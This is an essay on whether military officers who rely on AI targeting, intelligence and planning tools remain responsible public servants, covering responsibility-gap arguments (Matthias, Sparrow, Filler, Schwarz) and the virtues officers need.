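# Military officers, AI and public responsibility: the technical and moral virtues required

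## Military officers as public servants who use AI

Military officers are members of the armed forces who hold a commission from the state and may command others in its name. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify possible targets, summarize intelligence, draft plans and answer questions about personnel rules. In most of these uses, an officer still makes the formal decision, using the software's output as information. Philosophers and soldiers disagree about whether that is enough to keep the officer responsible, and about what knowledge and character an officer needs to be responsible in more than name.

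*Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023) describes a discussion in November 2022 at the University of Texas at El Paso among officer cadets, civilian undergraduates, philosophy lecturers and serving Air Force personnel. They considered a hypothetical case in which a target-identification tool built with machine learning (in which software derives its rules from examples) had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths in a combat zone. They debated who was most responsible, and the candidates included the analyst who used the tool, the developers who designed it, the senior leaders who adopted it and the operator who acted on its output. After half an hour, a young officer of the Security Forces, the Air Force's military police, gave the final answer: "The commander." Kuennen recalls that the officer seemed to find this obvious, but he reports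 no vote, and the length of the debate suggests that others in the room found it less obvious.

### The commission and the profession

A commission is the appointment by which a state makes someone an officer. The US Justice Department's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) concludes that a position is a federal office if it is continuing and the law gives it some of the government's sovereign powers, which include the authority "to command military force on behalf of the government". Advisers without legal authority and ordinary contractors who supply goods or services do not hold such an office. So if a company built the tool in the El Paso case, the commander held a share of the state's power but the tool's developers did not. A separate Justice Department opinion treats each promotion of a military officer as a new appointment to a new office,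 so the state renews its grant of power at every grade.

The constitutional rules on appointment keep the sources of appointing power few and visible, so that citizens can tell who chose their officeholders. Although these rules determine who may hold an office, they do not determine who is to blame when something goes wrong in it.

The standard account of officers as a profession comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which gives a profession three marks: expertise, corporateness and social responsibility. Swain and Pierce (2017) explain each in *The Profession of Arms*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers. The expertise is "the management of violence", a phrase Huntington took from Harold Lasswell, which covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning its activities and directing its operations. Corporateness is the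 members' sense of being a group apart, with a uniform, shared standards and a large say in who joins and who is promoted. Social responsibility means that the profession performs a service society cannot do without. In return, American society has given its armed forces custody of nuclear weapons, their own legal code and wide discretion in the use of lethal force.

AI affects discretion more directly than any other part of this bargain. Because society trusts professionals to apply their own skill, it lets them decide cases that rules do not settle. An officer who merely passes on a program's output uses that discretion without exercising the judgement that justified it.

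Huntington's book still has great authority. Jordan Beavis, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, notes that a recent chief of the Australian Army called its theories foundational. But *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier* argues that Huntington defined military expertise too narrowly, and that officers must also understand the political and social effects of what they do. Military expertise can also pass to civilians. Swain and Pierce recall that when nuclear deterrence became the central military problem, civilian economists and game theorists wrote the classic texts on it, because no officer had any experience of the subject. Something similar could happen with AI if the engineers who build a targeting system understand its faults and the officers who use it do not. Those officers would still have a duty to society but would lack some of the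 knowledge they need to fulfil it.

### Why Kuennen places responsibility on commanders

Kuennen, writing from US Air Force headquarters, sides with the young officer on legal, ethical and practical grounds. In law, commanders extend the President's authority over armed force, and they answer for how their forces use it. He adds the doctrine of command responsibility, which he summarises as making commanders liable for war crimes that their subordinates commit. The doctrine actually covers only commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In the El Paso case, it is not clear that anybody committed a crime, and software is not a subordinate. The law therefore gives Kuennen good reason to start with the commander, but it does not establish that the commander is to blame.

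The ethical argument rests on Huntington's third mark of a profession. Officers have a duty to defend society in a way that fits its values, whatever tools they use.

The practical reason for holding commanders responsible is that AI spreads responsibility over many people, while the commander has the final authority over whether and how a unit uses it. Somebody has to answer, so it is reasonable to expect the person in charge to do so. This is a sensible rule for running an organisation, but it is weaker as a claim about fairness, because it would apply equally to a commander who could not have discovered the fault. A ship's captain answers for the crew partly because the captain can find out what the crew is doing. Some philosophers hold that machines can cause harms for which nobody can fairly be responsible (a "responsibility gap"), and an appeal to good management does not answer them.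 Kuennen's claim is fairly modest, however, since he calls commanders "one primary locus" of responsibility and expects the norms to change as AI spreads.

Kuennen then distinguishes *objective responsibility*, the duty that the officer's role imposes to serve the public interest while using AI, from *subjective responsibility*, the officer's own sense of being responsible for what he or she does with AI. He explains why this sense matters using the psychologist James Rest's model, in which ethical behaviour requires sensitivity to what is morally at stake, judgement about what to do, the motivation to do it and the character to carry it through. A rule or a calculation of outcomes can help with the judgement, but it cannot make a tired officer notice that a flagged building might be a school, or care enough to hold up a strike. Kuennen argues that noticing and caring depend partly on whether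 the officer feels responsible, so he wants AI training to form character as well as teach technique.

An officer's sense of responsibility can differ from their actual responsibility. One officer may approve a list of targets and feel that the machine chose them, while another may feel guilty about a death that no reasonable check would have prevented. Kuennen's essay is an argument and gives no data on how often either happens.

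He could also rely on official policy. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 require its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. In 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said responsible AI was the only kind the department does. Practice has been less consistent. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets the Pentagon issued in 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent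 them all, and some were at an early stage. Still, the division that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### The kinds of military AI

Kuennen reads the Pentagon's principle as covering both lethal and non-lethal uses, from combat aircraft to talent-management software. Most AI systems that officers encounter are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions to a person who formally decides. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, contrasts this support with delegation, where a system executes actions once someone has authorised it.

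The leading American example of AI for target recommendation is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 experiment in searching drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, starts a targeting workflow from an observed threat, assesses the available assets and presents a commander with options. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, after the United States had begun Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

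That figure measures pace and doesn't show how many of the 13,000 were the right targets. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths does not by itself show that the software caused them, but those who credit it with saving lives bear the burden of proof.

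Intelligence summaries shape what officers believe before anyone proposes a target. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A report, prepared with AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated within the US military. It was false, and the military had already started to make plans in response. Lillis and Cohen rely on unnamed sources, so the details need some caution.

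Staffs can use general-purpose chatbots for planning. The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot for sensitive but unclassified work, to its internal platform GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* says staff at Northern Command, which is responsible for the defence of North America, might use the tool to coordinate disaster relief and allocate resources. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, in a department of somewhat more than 3 million people, according to Graham's September article *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

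The use of AI in personnel and administrative work gets less attention than its use in targeting. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that draws on approved US Army procedures. A recruiter can ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. Mistakes are less serious here than in targeting, but a wrong answer may keep an eligible citizen out of the army. The chatbot also handles many questions that would otherwise go to senior recruiters and station commanders, so experienced people see fewer of the answers.

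An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is contested, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a likely case from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Investigators found an Nvidia chip, cameras and apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred that the drone had guided itself. They are a party to the war and were reasoning from wreckage, though a missing antenna is hard to explain in a remotely piloted aircraft. The United States is also organising for such weapons. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance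 Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a memorandum of 30 September that orders a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

### Basic terms and the question in three parts

A person is *responsible* for a decision if it and its results can fairly be attributed to them. They are *accountable* for it if they have to explain it to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. People often use the two words interchangeably, and some of the debaters in El Paso may have been answering different questions. A commander can be accountable for an error without being responsible for it, as when an inquiry summons him and then clears him. He can also be responsible for an error that nobody ever asks about.

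A system is *opaque* when its users, and often its developers, cannot see how it got from input to output. Its output can sometimes still be checked. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* gives the example of Australian artillery, which lets a computer generate firing data but requires an independent manual check against maps and safety traces before anyone fires. An officer looking at a target that software has assembled from many data feeds may have no independent check, or none that is quick enough.

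*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays a story from the journalist Katrina Manson about an Army artillery targeter. He was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, though he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. The story doesn't prove automation bias, because the machine may have been right each time and he may have had no evidence against it. It is still worrying, because he was poorly placed to check whether the machine was right.

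A *virtue* is a stable disposition, formed by practice, to notice what matters, judge it well and act on it. Kuennen counts the capacity for responsibility as a virtue in this sense. Following Aristotle, he holds that excellence becomes apparent over time, so one correct decision with an AI tool is weak evidence of an officer's virtue.

Whether officers who rely on AI can still be responsible public servants depends on three questions. The first is whether they can judge for themselves, which requires some knowledge of where the tool fails, enough time, and evidence that does not come from the tool. The second is whether the decision is theirs. An officer might weigh the options on a screen with great care and still have a poor claim to have made the decision, if the software had already discarded the options that mattered. The third is whether others can call them to account, which requires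 that someone outside can get an explanation and act on it.

Reports to Congress are one way elected representatives learn what the armed forces do in the public's name. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) described in June how officials were using the department's AI to produce these reports. If the person who signs such a report has not worked through its contents, members of Congress who question that person may learn little beyond what the software wrote.

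## Arguments about who is responsible when AI shapes a decision

In an imaginary case, a lieutenant colonel must decide within fifteen minutes whether to strike a warehouse on the edge of a town. A decision-support system has combined drone video, phone records and older intelligence reports, identified the building as a rocket store and recommended it as a target. Her intelligence officer agrees, and her legal adviser considers the likely harm to civilians acceptable. She watches the video, asks two sensible questions and approves the strike. The building turns out to be a flour store where families were sheltering, and eleven people die. An inquiry later finds that the software had merged the records of two different buildings. No check the colonel or her staff could have made in the time they had would have exposed the mistake.

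Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control, meaning she could have acted otherwise and her choice made the difference. She must also have known what she was doing, or have been at fault for not knowing. The colonel could have refused the strike, so she had at least some control. She did not know she was attacking a shelter, and her ignorance does not seem to be her fault.

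### How Matthias and Sparrow arrive at a gap

Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, usually in a manual, and so hands control of it to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results of using it as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

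Learning machines upset this arrangement because their rules change during use, so a manual cannot specify in advance what they will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. Engineers also cannot read what a neural network has learned, because it is stored as numerical weights on many connections. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator therefore has enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible under the usual rules.

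Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is closer to the colonel's case. Its developers tuned it to avoid missing a cancer, which meant more false alarms, and intended it for places without a senior pathologist. He rejects the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every diagnosis, because nobody would need the program where such an expert was available. Armed forces buy targeting software for a similar reason. The colonel's staff would have had little use for its recommendations if they had had time to work each one out from the raw evidence.

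Matthias's argument proves less than it seems to. Developers often freeze a system's rules before they deliver it. If a user then cannot foresee an error, the reason is that the system is opaque and was tested too little, not that it rewrites itself. Control also comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* puts his point in those terms: the less people can intervene in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. This concession is important because it shifts the question from the particular error to the earlier decision to sell or use a machine that would make such errors. Several replies to him make the same shift.

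Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stronger conclusion by adding a premise about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried in this case. The designers built a system to make choices they could not predict, and the officer who sent it out did not choose this target. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that responsibility goes with autonomy, so the case against the humans weakens as the machine becomes more autonomous. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's concession that we could still insist on blaming the officer, but only by making officers answer for "actions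 over which they had no control".

Sparrow starts from the premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless some person is morally and legally responsible for the deaths. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who decided to kill them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. He accepts that war produces some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but objects only to a means of fighting that typically produces them.

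Sparrow thought that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for some time, although he expected the pace of battle to force humans out eventually. By that test, the colonel's case leaves no responsibility gap, because she approved the strike. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) gives a reason for doubt. It treats a decision as the output of a process, much as a dish is the output of a recipe. On this view, if software has sorted the evidence and listed the courses of action, the commander has lost much of her control before she looks at the screen. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) similarly argues, against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, that even if machines do not decide as humans do, they change the human's part in deciding. The colonel could approve or reject the strike on the warehouse, but she could not see the buildings the software had passed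 over or that two records had been merged.

Few of these writers blame the software. *AI and the future of IR* argues that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" a moral agent needs, roughly the ability to examine and change one's own reasons. If anyone is responsible for the eleven deaths, it is a person or an institution.

### Four gaps in place of one

The word "responsibility" covers several relations between people, and philosophers now distinguish four gaps where Matthias described one.

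| Gap | What is missing | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can justly blame for the harm | The colonel, her staff and the developers may all have taken reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who understand what they did well enough to explain it to those it affected | The colonel can tell the survivors little more than that the software flagged the building |
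| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the citizens and institutions entitled to judge it | The inquiry found the cause, but secrecy rules or a contractor's trade secrets could have prevented that |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties before anything goes wrong, and are able and willing to meet them | Perhaps nobody thought it was their job to ask how the software matched records |

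All four can affect an officer, but the lack of public accountability bears most directly on her office. A driver whose car injures somebody owes an explanation to the victim and perhaps to a court. The colonel also owes one to her fellow citizens, even if she did nothing wrong, because she used power that the state gave her to use in their name. Active responsibility also concerns her closely. It overlaps with what Kuennen calls subjective responsibility, the officer's own sense of being responsible, but it also requires knowledge and means. She can strengthen it before the strike by asking where the software tends to fail and who has checked.

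A culpability gap may be nothing to regret. If everyone took reasonable care, no one deserves blame, and it would be unjust for a military to insist on finding a culprit. But an institution that finds no culprit may also stop explaining what happened and correcting it. A military can also close the culpability gap and leave others open. For example, a court martial might convict a careless analyst while the public never learns how the software worked.

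### Many hands and the nearest human

Matthias describes harms for which nobody is at fault. In large organisations, it is more common for many people to be slightly at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* finds this problem in the use of AI for decisions about going to war. It could easily arise in the warehouse case too. Suppose the inquiry learns that an engineer chose a crude way to match records, a test team tried it on too few buildings, an officer in the capital approved the tool for use in towns, and an analyst left an outdated report in the database. None of them knew of the others' shortcuts, and no single lapse would have killed anybody by itself.

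In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by an American defence institute, Lukas Filler argues that when an organisation breaks a lethal decision into data collection, classification, scoring and recommendation, each participant can think of himself as a technician who contributed to the decision but did not make it. Filler compares this with Hannah Arendt's account of mid-twentieth-century bureaucracies, in which administrative procedure diluted everyone's responsibility.

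Armed forces can partly solve this problem by assigning duties in advance. Schulzke makes this reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relying on the chain of command to settle who is responsible for what. This works well against the problem of many hands but less well against Matthias's argument, because a hierarchy can only distribute fault that exists. The chain of command also covers only the armed forces, and the engineer who matched the records probably worked for a company.

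In trend's *KI im Krieg*, the ethicist Benedikt Bussmann cites a German military maxim that responsibility is indivisible. Asked about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Bussmann says responsibility remains with those who deployed a system they knew they could not fully control. He recently moved from university research to the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which has an interest in where the blame falls, but he does not excuse developers. He wants everyone involved, including developers, to work out their own share of the responsibility.

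Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, even though he had little control over it, and so protect the system's reputation and the people who built and bought it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

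The colonel is in this position. Her name is on the approval, and the members of the inquiry can understand what she did more easily than they can follow an argument about record matching. Filler sees the same pattern in armed forces generally, where senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control, and people below them are held accountable. But the colonel could also shift the blame onto her analyst by telling the inquiry that he should have caught the error, when she knows that he could see no more of it than she could.

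### What command responsibility covers

The doctrine of command responsibility, which Kuennen invoked, concerns crimes by subordinates, and it fits the warehouse case no better than the El Paso case. A war crime normally requires a guilty mind, which software does not have. A commander also cannot control software as she controls a subordinate, because software does not understand orders and threats of punishment do not deter it. The colonel could not have known of the error, and afterwards there was nobody to punish for it.

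A lawyer might extend the doctrine by comparing a commander who keeps a faulty system in use with one who ignores the conduct of unruly troops. The comparison is fair if she has had warnings. If her unit had already struck two wrong buildings on the software's recommendations and she had carried on, she would resemble a commander who hears reports of looting and does nothing. The comparison doesn't help assign responsibility for the first error, which nobody had reason to expect.

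Filler relies on a broader idea of command. Under US Navy regulations a captain is responsible for her ship even while she is asleep, and the Navy may relieve her after a collision she had no direct part in, though relief from command is not a criminal conviction. Filler says that leaders are not punished for every failure, and that they lose their posts for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. This accountability comes with the office, and an officer accepts it when she takes command. It would let the armed forces question the colonel and perhaps replace her, but it would not show that she deserves blame for eleven deaths.

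### Accepting responsibility in advance

When nobody deserves the blame for what a machine does, someone could still agree to take responsibility for it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever autonomous machines do. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* similarly proposes that, in decisions on going to war, AI oversight bodies take responsibility on behalf of machines that cannot bear it. Sparrow's own wording leaves some room for this, since he writes that the respect we owe an enemy requires someone either to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them or to be a person whom others can hold responsible.

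Accepting responsibility does not achieve much by itself, however. A man who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but nobody thinks he spent the money. If a general had signed for the colonel's software, the families could have questioned him and the state could have dismissed him, which would have secured accountability. But the general still would not have made the choice, which he knew nothing about, and a court that punished him as if he had would be punishing him for promising to answer for it.

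But the general controls whether he signs, and he can learn a good deal beforehand by asking how often the system errs, on what kinds of target, and what its testers left out. If he signs without asking, he deserves blame for that.

Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, focus on the choice of system. Nalin is an Italian Army officer and Tripodi teaches ethics at the US Marine Corps University. They start from Ann-Katrien Oimann's survey, which divides the debate between those who think the responsibility gap can be closed and those who think it cannot. The optimists look to technical solutions, practical arrangements or holding the system itself responsible. Nalin and Tripodi hope to bridge the two camps with a catalogue of AI systems that would use technical, ethical and cultural criteria to list the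 missions each system suits. Commanders who deliberately use a different system when a suitable one is available would be responsible for the harm. If they use the suitable system and it still fails, and an inquiry finds no fault among the developers either, Nalin and Tripodi would treat the failure like an honest human mistake and accept it as unpredictable.

Whether the colonel was to blame would then depend on whether the catalogue listed her software as suitable for identifying buildings in towns. An officer could follow this rule in practice, which is an advantage over most of the philosophical proposals. But it leaves the gap in place for failures in good faith, and people would have to tolerate that. This is reasonable for rare accidents but much less so at the pace of the American campaign against Iran, where Harper's figures came to about 340 targets a day. If software were wrong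 about one target in a hundred, in a way that no officer could detect, the force would strike three or four wrong targets a day. Anyone who knew the error rate could have foreseen such strikes, though not which targets would be wrong. Whoever decided to use the system on that scale cannot call the total an accident, and Sparrow's objection to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible applies again.

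The cultural criterion, which concerns how willing people are to accept decisions by machines, is also doubtful. Nalin and Tripodi suggest estimating this willingness from how widely and how long people have used a device, but the people in the flour store had no say in that use.

### Filler's claim that institutions create the gap

Filler denies that the technology creates any gap in responsibility. In his view a gap appears only when an institution allows one, deliberately or through negligence. Weapons have never had intentions, and the intent behind a rifle shot or a cruise missile has always been the intent of the person who ordered it. Human judgement in battle has also always been opaque, because fear, memory and haste affect it in ways an inquiry can seldom reconstruct. A machine that logs the information it used and the options it rejected may leave a better record than a tired staff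 officer.

Such a record provides *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. Filler distinguishes this from accountability, which requires a human being to answer for what happened. The warehouse inquiry, for example, had a complete technical explanation once it had traced the error to two merged records, but it had still not settled whether anyone had to answer for the deaths.

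Filler argues that commanders exercise most of their control before an attack, through the tests, operational limits and authorisations that determine what a system may do, because nobody can interrupt every split-second step. He therefore holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for judgement in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the legal framework. In his view, a commander must understand the limits of the training data and how the system fails, and be able to explain when and why it is reliable. A commander who cannot do this "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

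By this standard, if the colonel could not have explained when the software was likely to fail, she was at fault for relying on it at all. Whoever issued it to her without training shares that fault and probably bears more of it. But if she could have explained it, and the error was one that competent testers had not found, Filler cannot identify a culprit either. He instead offers a "moral remainder", the burden that stays with a leader even after a justified use of force. A decent commander would surely feel that burden, but feeling it is not the same as deserving blame. His claim that every gap is an institution's choice is therefore too strong, although it probably holds for the many cases in which somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning.

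Filler and Sparrow agree more than they appear to, since both think it wrong to use a weapon if nobody can answer for its effects. Filler believes that testing, restrictions and education can enable commanders to understand many systems, whereas Sparrow expects the systems to become too autonomous for commanders to understand. They disagree mainly about what tests can establish about a system, a question that philosophical argument cannot settle.

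An officer can also incur guilt by refusing to use AI. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process, when a more precise AI option is available, accepts deaths that she could have avoided. He counts this as a case of "dirty hands", the guilt that leaders incur when every option does harm. If the colonel had switched the software off and her staff had then misidentified twice as many buildings by hand, she could not have claimed innocence. But Filler also describes the AI option as less proven, and a commander can hardly know that a tool is more precise until somebody has proved it. Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. Without a good comparison, an officer who prefers a method whose failures she understands is being prudent. Elsewhere in his chapter, Filler himself allows that a simpler and more predictable system may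 be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

### Schwarz's objection to "responsible AI"

Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, doubts that better-designed systems and procedures can supply what is missing. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argues that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces in which AI is becoming basic infrastructure. She applies this criticism to the phrase "responsible AI" in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026). Work on responsible AI is mostly about how to build responsibility into a system's design and satisfy the law of war at each stage of the system's life. Schwarz considers this work important but objects that what is lawful is not always ethical. She fears that the phrase will hollow out ethical thinking about what the technology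 does in war.

Her alternative begins with the Latin roots of the word "responsibility", which mean to pledge in return. On this account, being responsible means answering to other people, including everyone affected by a use of force, and regarding them as human beings and not as data points. The etymology proves little by itself, since a word's origin doesn't determine what people owe each other. But the idea is supported elsewhere in the debate by Sparrow's very similar claim that grieving relatives are entitled to an answer.

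The colonel's strike complied almost perfectly with the rules. She used an issued tool, took legal advice and stayed within her authority. On Schwarz's account, none of this shows whether she or anyone else in the process thought of the people who might be in the building as people she would have to answer to. Filler shares this worry, calling AI a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. They disagree about the remedy. Filler recommends "responsibility by design", an idea Schwarz lists among the initiatives that draw attention away from ethics.

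The legal adviser's review exists to protect the people in the building, and an armed force that took it less seriously would probably kill more of them. Schwarz does not propose to abandon the review, but she argues that completing it can make an officer feel that there is nothing left to consider. Her argument does not establish how often this happens.

Schwarz would also have governments ask less about what makes a weapon legally compliant and more about whether present practice is leading to a more violent future. A lieutenant colonel with fifteen minutes to decide cannot answer that question and has no authority to settle it. Ministers and generals decide how many targets a force will try to strike in a day, and they can judge that pace properly only if officers like her report honestly how little they could check.

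## The moral virtues that responsible use requires

The colonel who approved the strike on the flour store broke no rule. A better rule, such as requiring staff to confirm every building from a source the software has not used, would probably save lives in cases like hers. But an officer also has to act when the rules give no answer or a bad one, and many military ethicists think her actions then depend on her character.

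### Where rules run out

Toms (2023), in *Officers of Character*, gives four reasons why obeying the law is not enough for an officer. By law she means every binding instruction, including rules of engagement and operations orders. Some laws are wicked, such as the Nazi race laws of 1935. Some matters, such as cyberwarfare, have hardly any law yet. A law may also be too general for the case at hand, and a dishonest officer can keep to the letter of a good law while defeating its purpose. Toms compares the laws of war with tax law to explain why they tend to be too general. Millions of people file tax returns every year, so legislators find the gaps and close them. Wars are less frequent and less alike, so lawmakers have fewer chances to learn.

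Toms illustrates this with four US Navy SEALs on a mission against a Taliban leader in 2005. Three goatherds found their hiding place. The SEALs had no rope to tie the men up, their radio was not working, and the goatherds might alert the Taliban if released. Toms says the officer in charge had only his character to guide him. The example is weaker than she thinks, because the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and the goatherds may well have been civilians. The officer mostly needed the courage to follow the law even though doing so might get him killed. An officer using AI is more likely to face a real gap in the rules. She may be ordered to review each of the software's recommendations without being told for how long or against what evidence, so she can comply by glancing at the screen.

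A system can also identify a lawful target and miss a reason not to attack it. The philosopher Michael Walzer discussed "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights and sees that the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law allows him to shoot, but some soldiers have found they could not. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that targeting software may correctly classify such a man as an enemy combatant without indicating that he is bathing. They take no position on whether killing him would be wrong. They argue that somebody should be able to consider the question, and that the user of an opaque system cannot tell which facts it took into account.

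Developers could train a system to flag bathers, though they could not train it on every fact that might matter. Wood and Rebera are less convincing when they argue that nobody can write down this human sensitivity as rules because, if anyone could, engineers would probably have programmed it already. Machine learning is useful largely because software can pick up patterns that nobody has written down, so machines may get better at noticing such things. Even if they do, the officer will still have to decide whether to spare the man and answer for her decision.

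### Aristotle on virtue and practical wisdom

Aristotle held that people acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire skills, and that each moral virtue lies at a mean between two vices. Courage, for instance, lies between cowardice and recklessness. The mean depends on the situation and is not an average. The right amount of caution differs between a river crossing and a parade, and people find it by reasoning and taking good advice. Toms adds Plato's comparison of a courageous soldier to wool dyed so thoroughly that no washing removes the colour.

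Aristotle also distinguished people by how they respond to knowing what they should do. Suppose three officers know they ought to check a doubtful target before approving it. The first approves it unchecked because she wants to go to bed. The second checks it, but has to force herself. The third checks it willingly, because she cares whether the software has correctly identified the people in the building. On his account, only the third officer has the virtue. An armed force would be content with either the second or the third, but the second is more likely to skip the check when she is under more strain.

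A person needs practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, to know what the other virtues require in a particular case. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe it as the ability to recognise and weigh what is morally important in a situation and to deliberate well about what to do. They quote Aristotle's remark that it is hard to act "to the right person, to the right extent, at the right time". Practical wisdom differs from cleverness because it serves only good ends. An officer who can get software to produce a justification for any strike is clever but not wise. Officers who have rules to follow still need practical wisdom, because someone has to interpret each rule and notice when a case is an exception.

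According to Rebera and Wood, a well-trained soldier can apply a rule in an easy case as fast as a virtuous one can see what to do. In a hard case, they concede, virtue is not necessarily faster or more reliable than rules, since both soldiers have to think. An officer of excellent character therefore still needs time to think, but armed forces often buy AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it.

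### Six virtues at an AI-supported desk

A major in the eleventh hour of a night shift might have forty possible targets queued by her decision-support system and a general who wants her to clear them by dawn.

The officer needs practical wisdom to see which entries deserve most of her attention. A radar on a bare hill may need little thought, while a man loading a van outside a clinic needs a good deal. She would fail if she let a completed checklist make the decision for her, or if she deliberated so long over every entry that an enemy battery went on shelling her own side's troops. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why software cannot settle such questions by rejecting any strike likely to kill more than a fixed number of civilians. The risk an officer may justly take depends on how important the target is, whether she has a safer way to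 attack it and what the political consequences would be. Biggar adds that proportionality also protects enemy soldiers, since an army should kill no more of them than it needs to.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears "moral deskilling", in which people lose practical wisdom because machines take over the choices that exercise it. Biggar replies that drone pilots gain experience of hard decisions without the pain, fear and anger that distort judgement on a battlefield, so they are "differently skilled, not de-skilled". His reply works for pilots who still make the decisions, but it is less reassuring about the major, because her software selected and ranked the forty entries.

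Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and false modesty, and honesty about one's limits lies there too. A boastful major tells the general that she will clear the queue of targets by dawn. A falsely modest major says that she is no good with computers and leaves the decisions to a captain who knows no more than she does. An honest major reports that she has properly checked nine targets, is too tired to check the rest and wants someone to relieve her. Wood and Rebera say that a nap is sometimes the right operational decision, though few armies reward officers for admitting that they need one.

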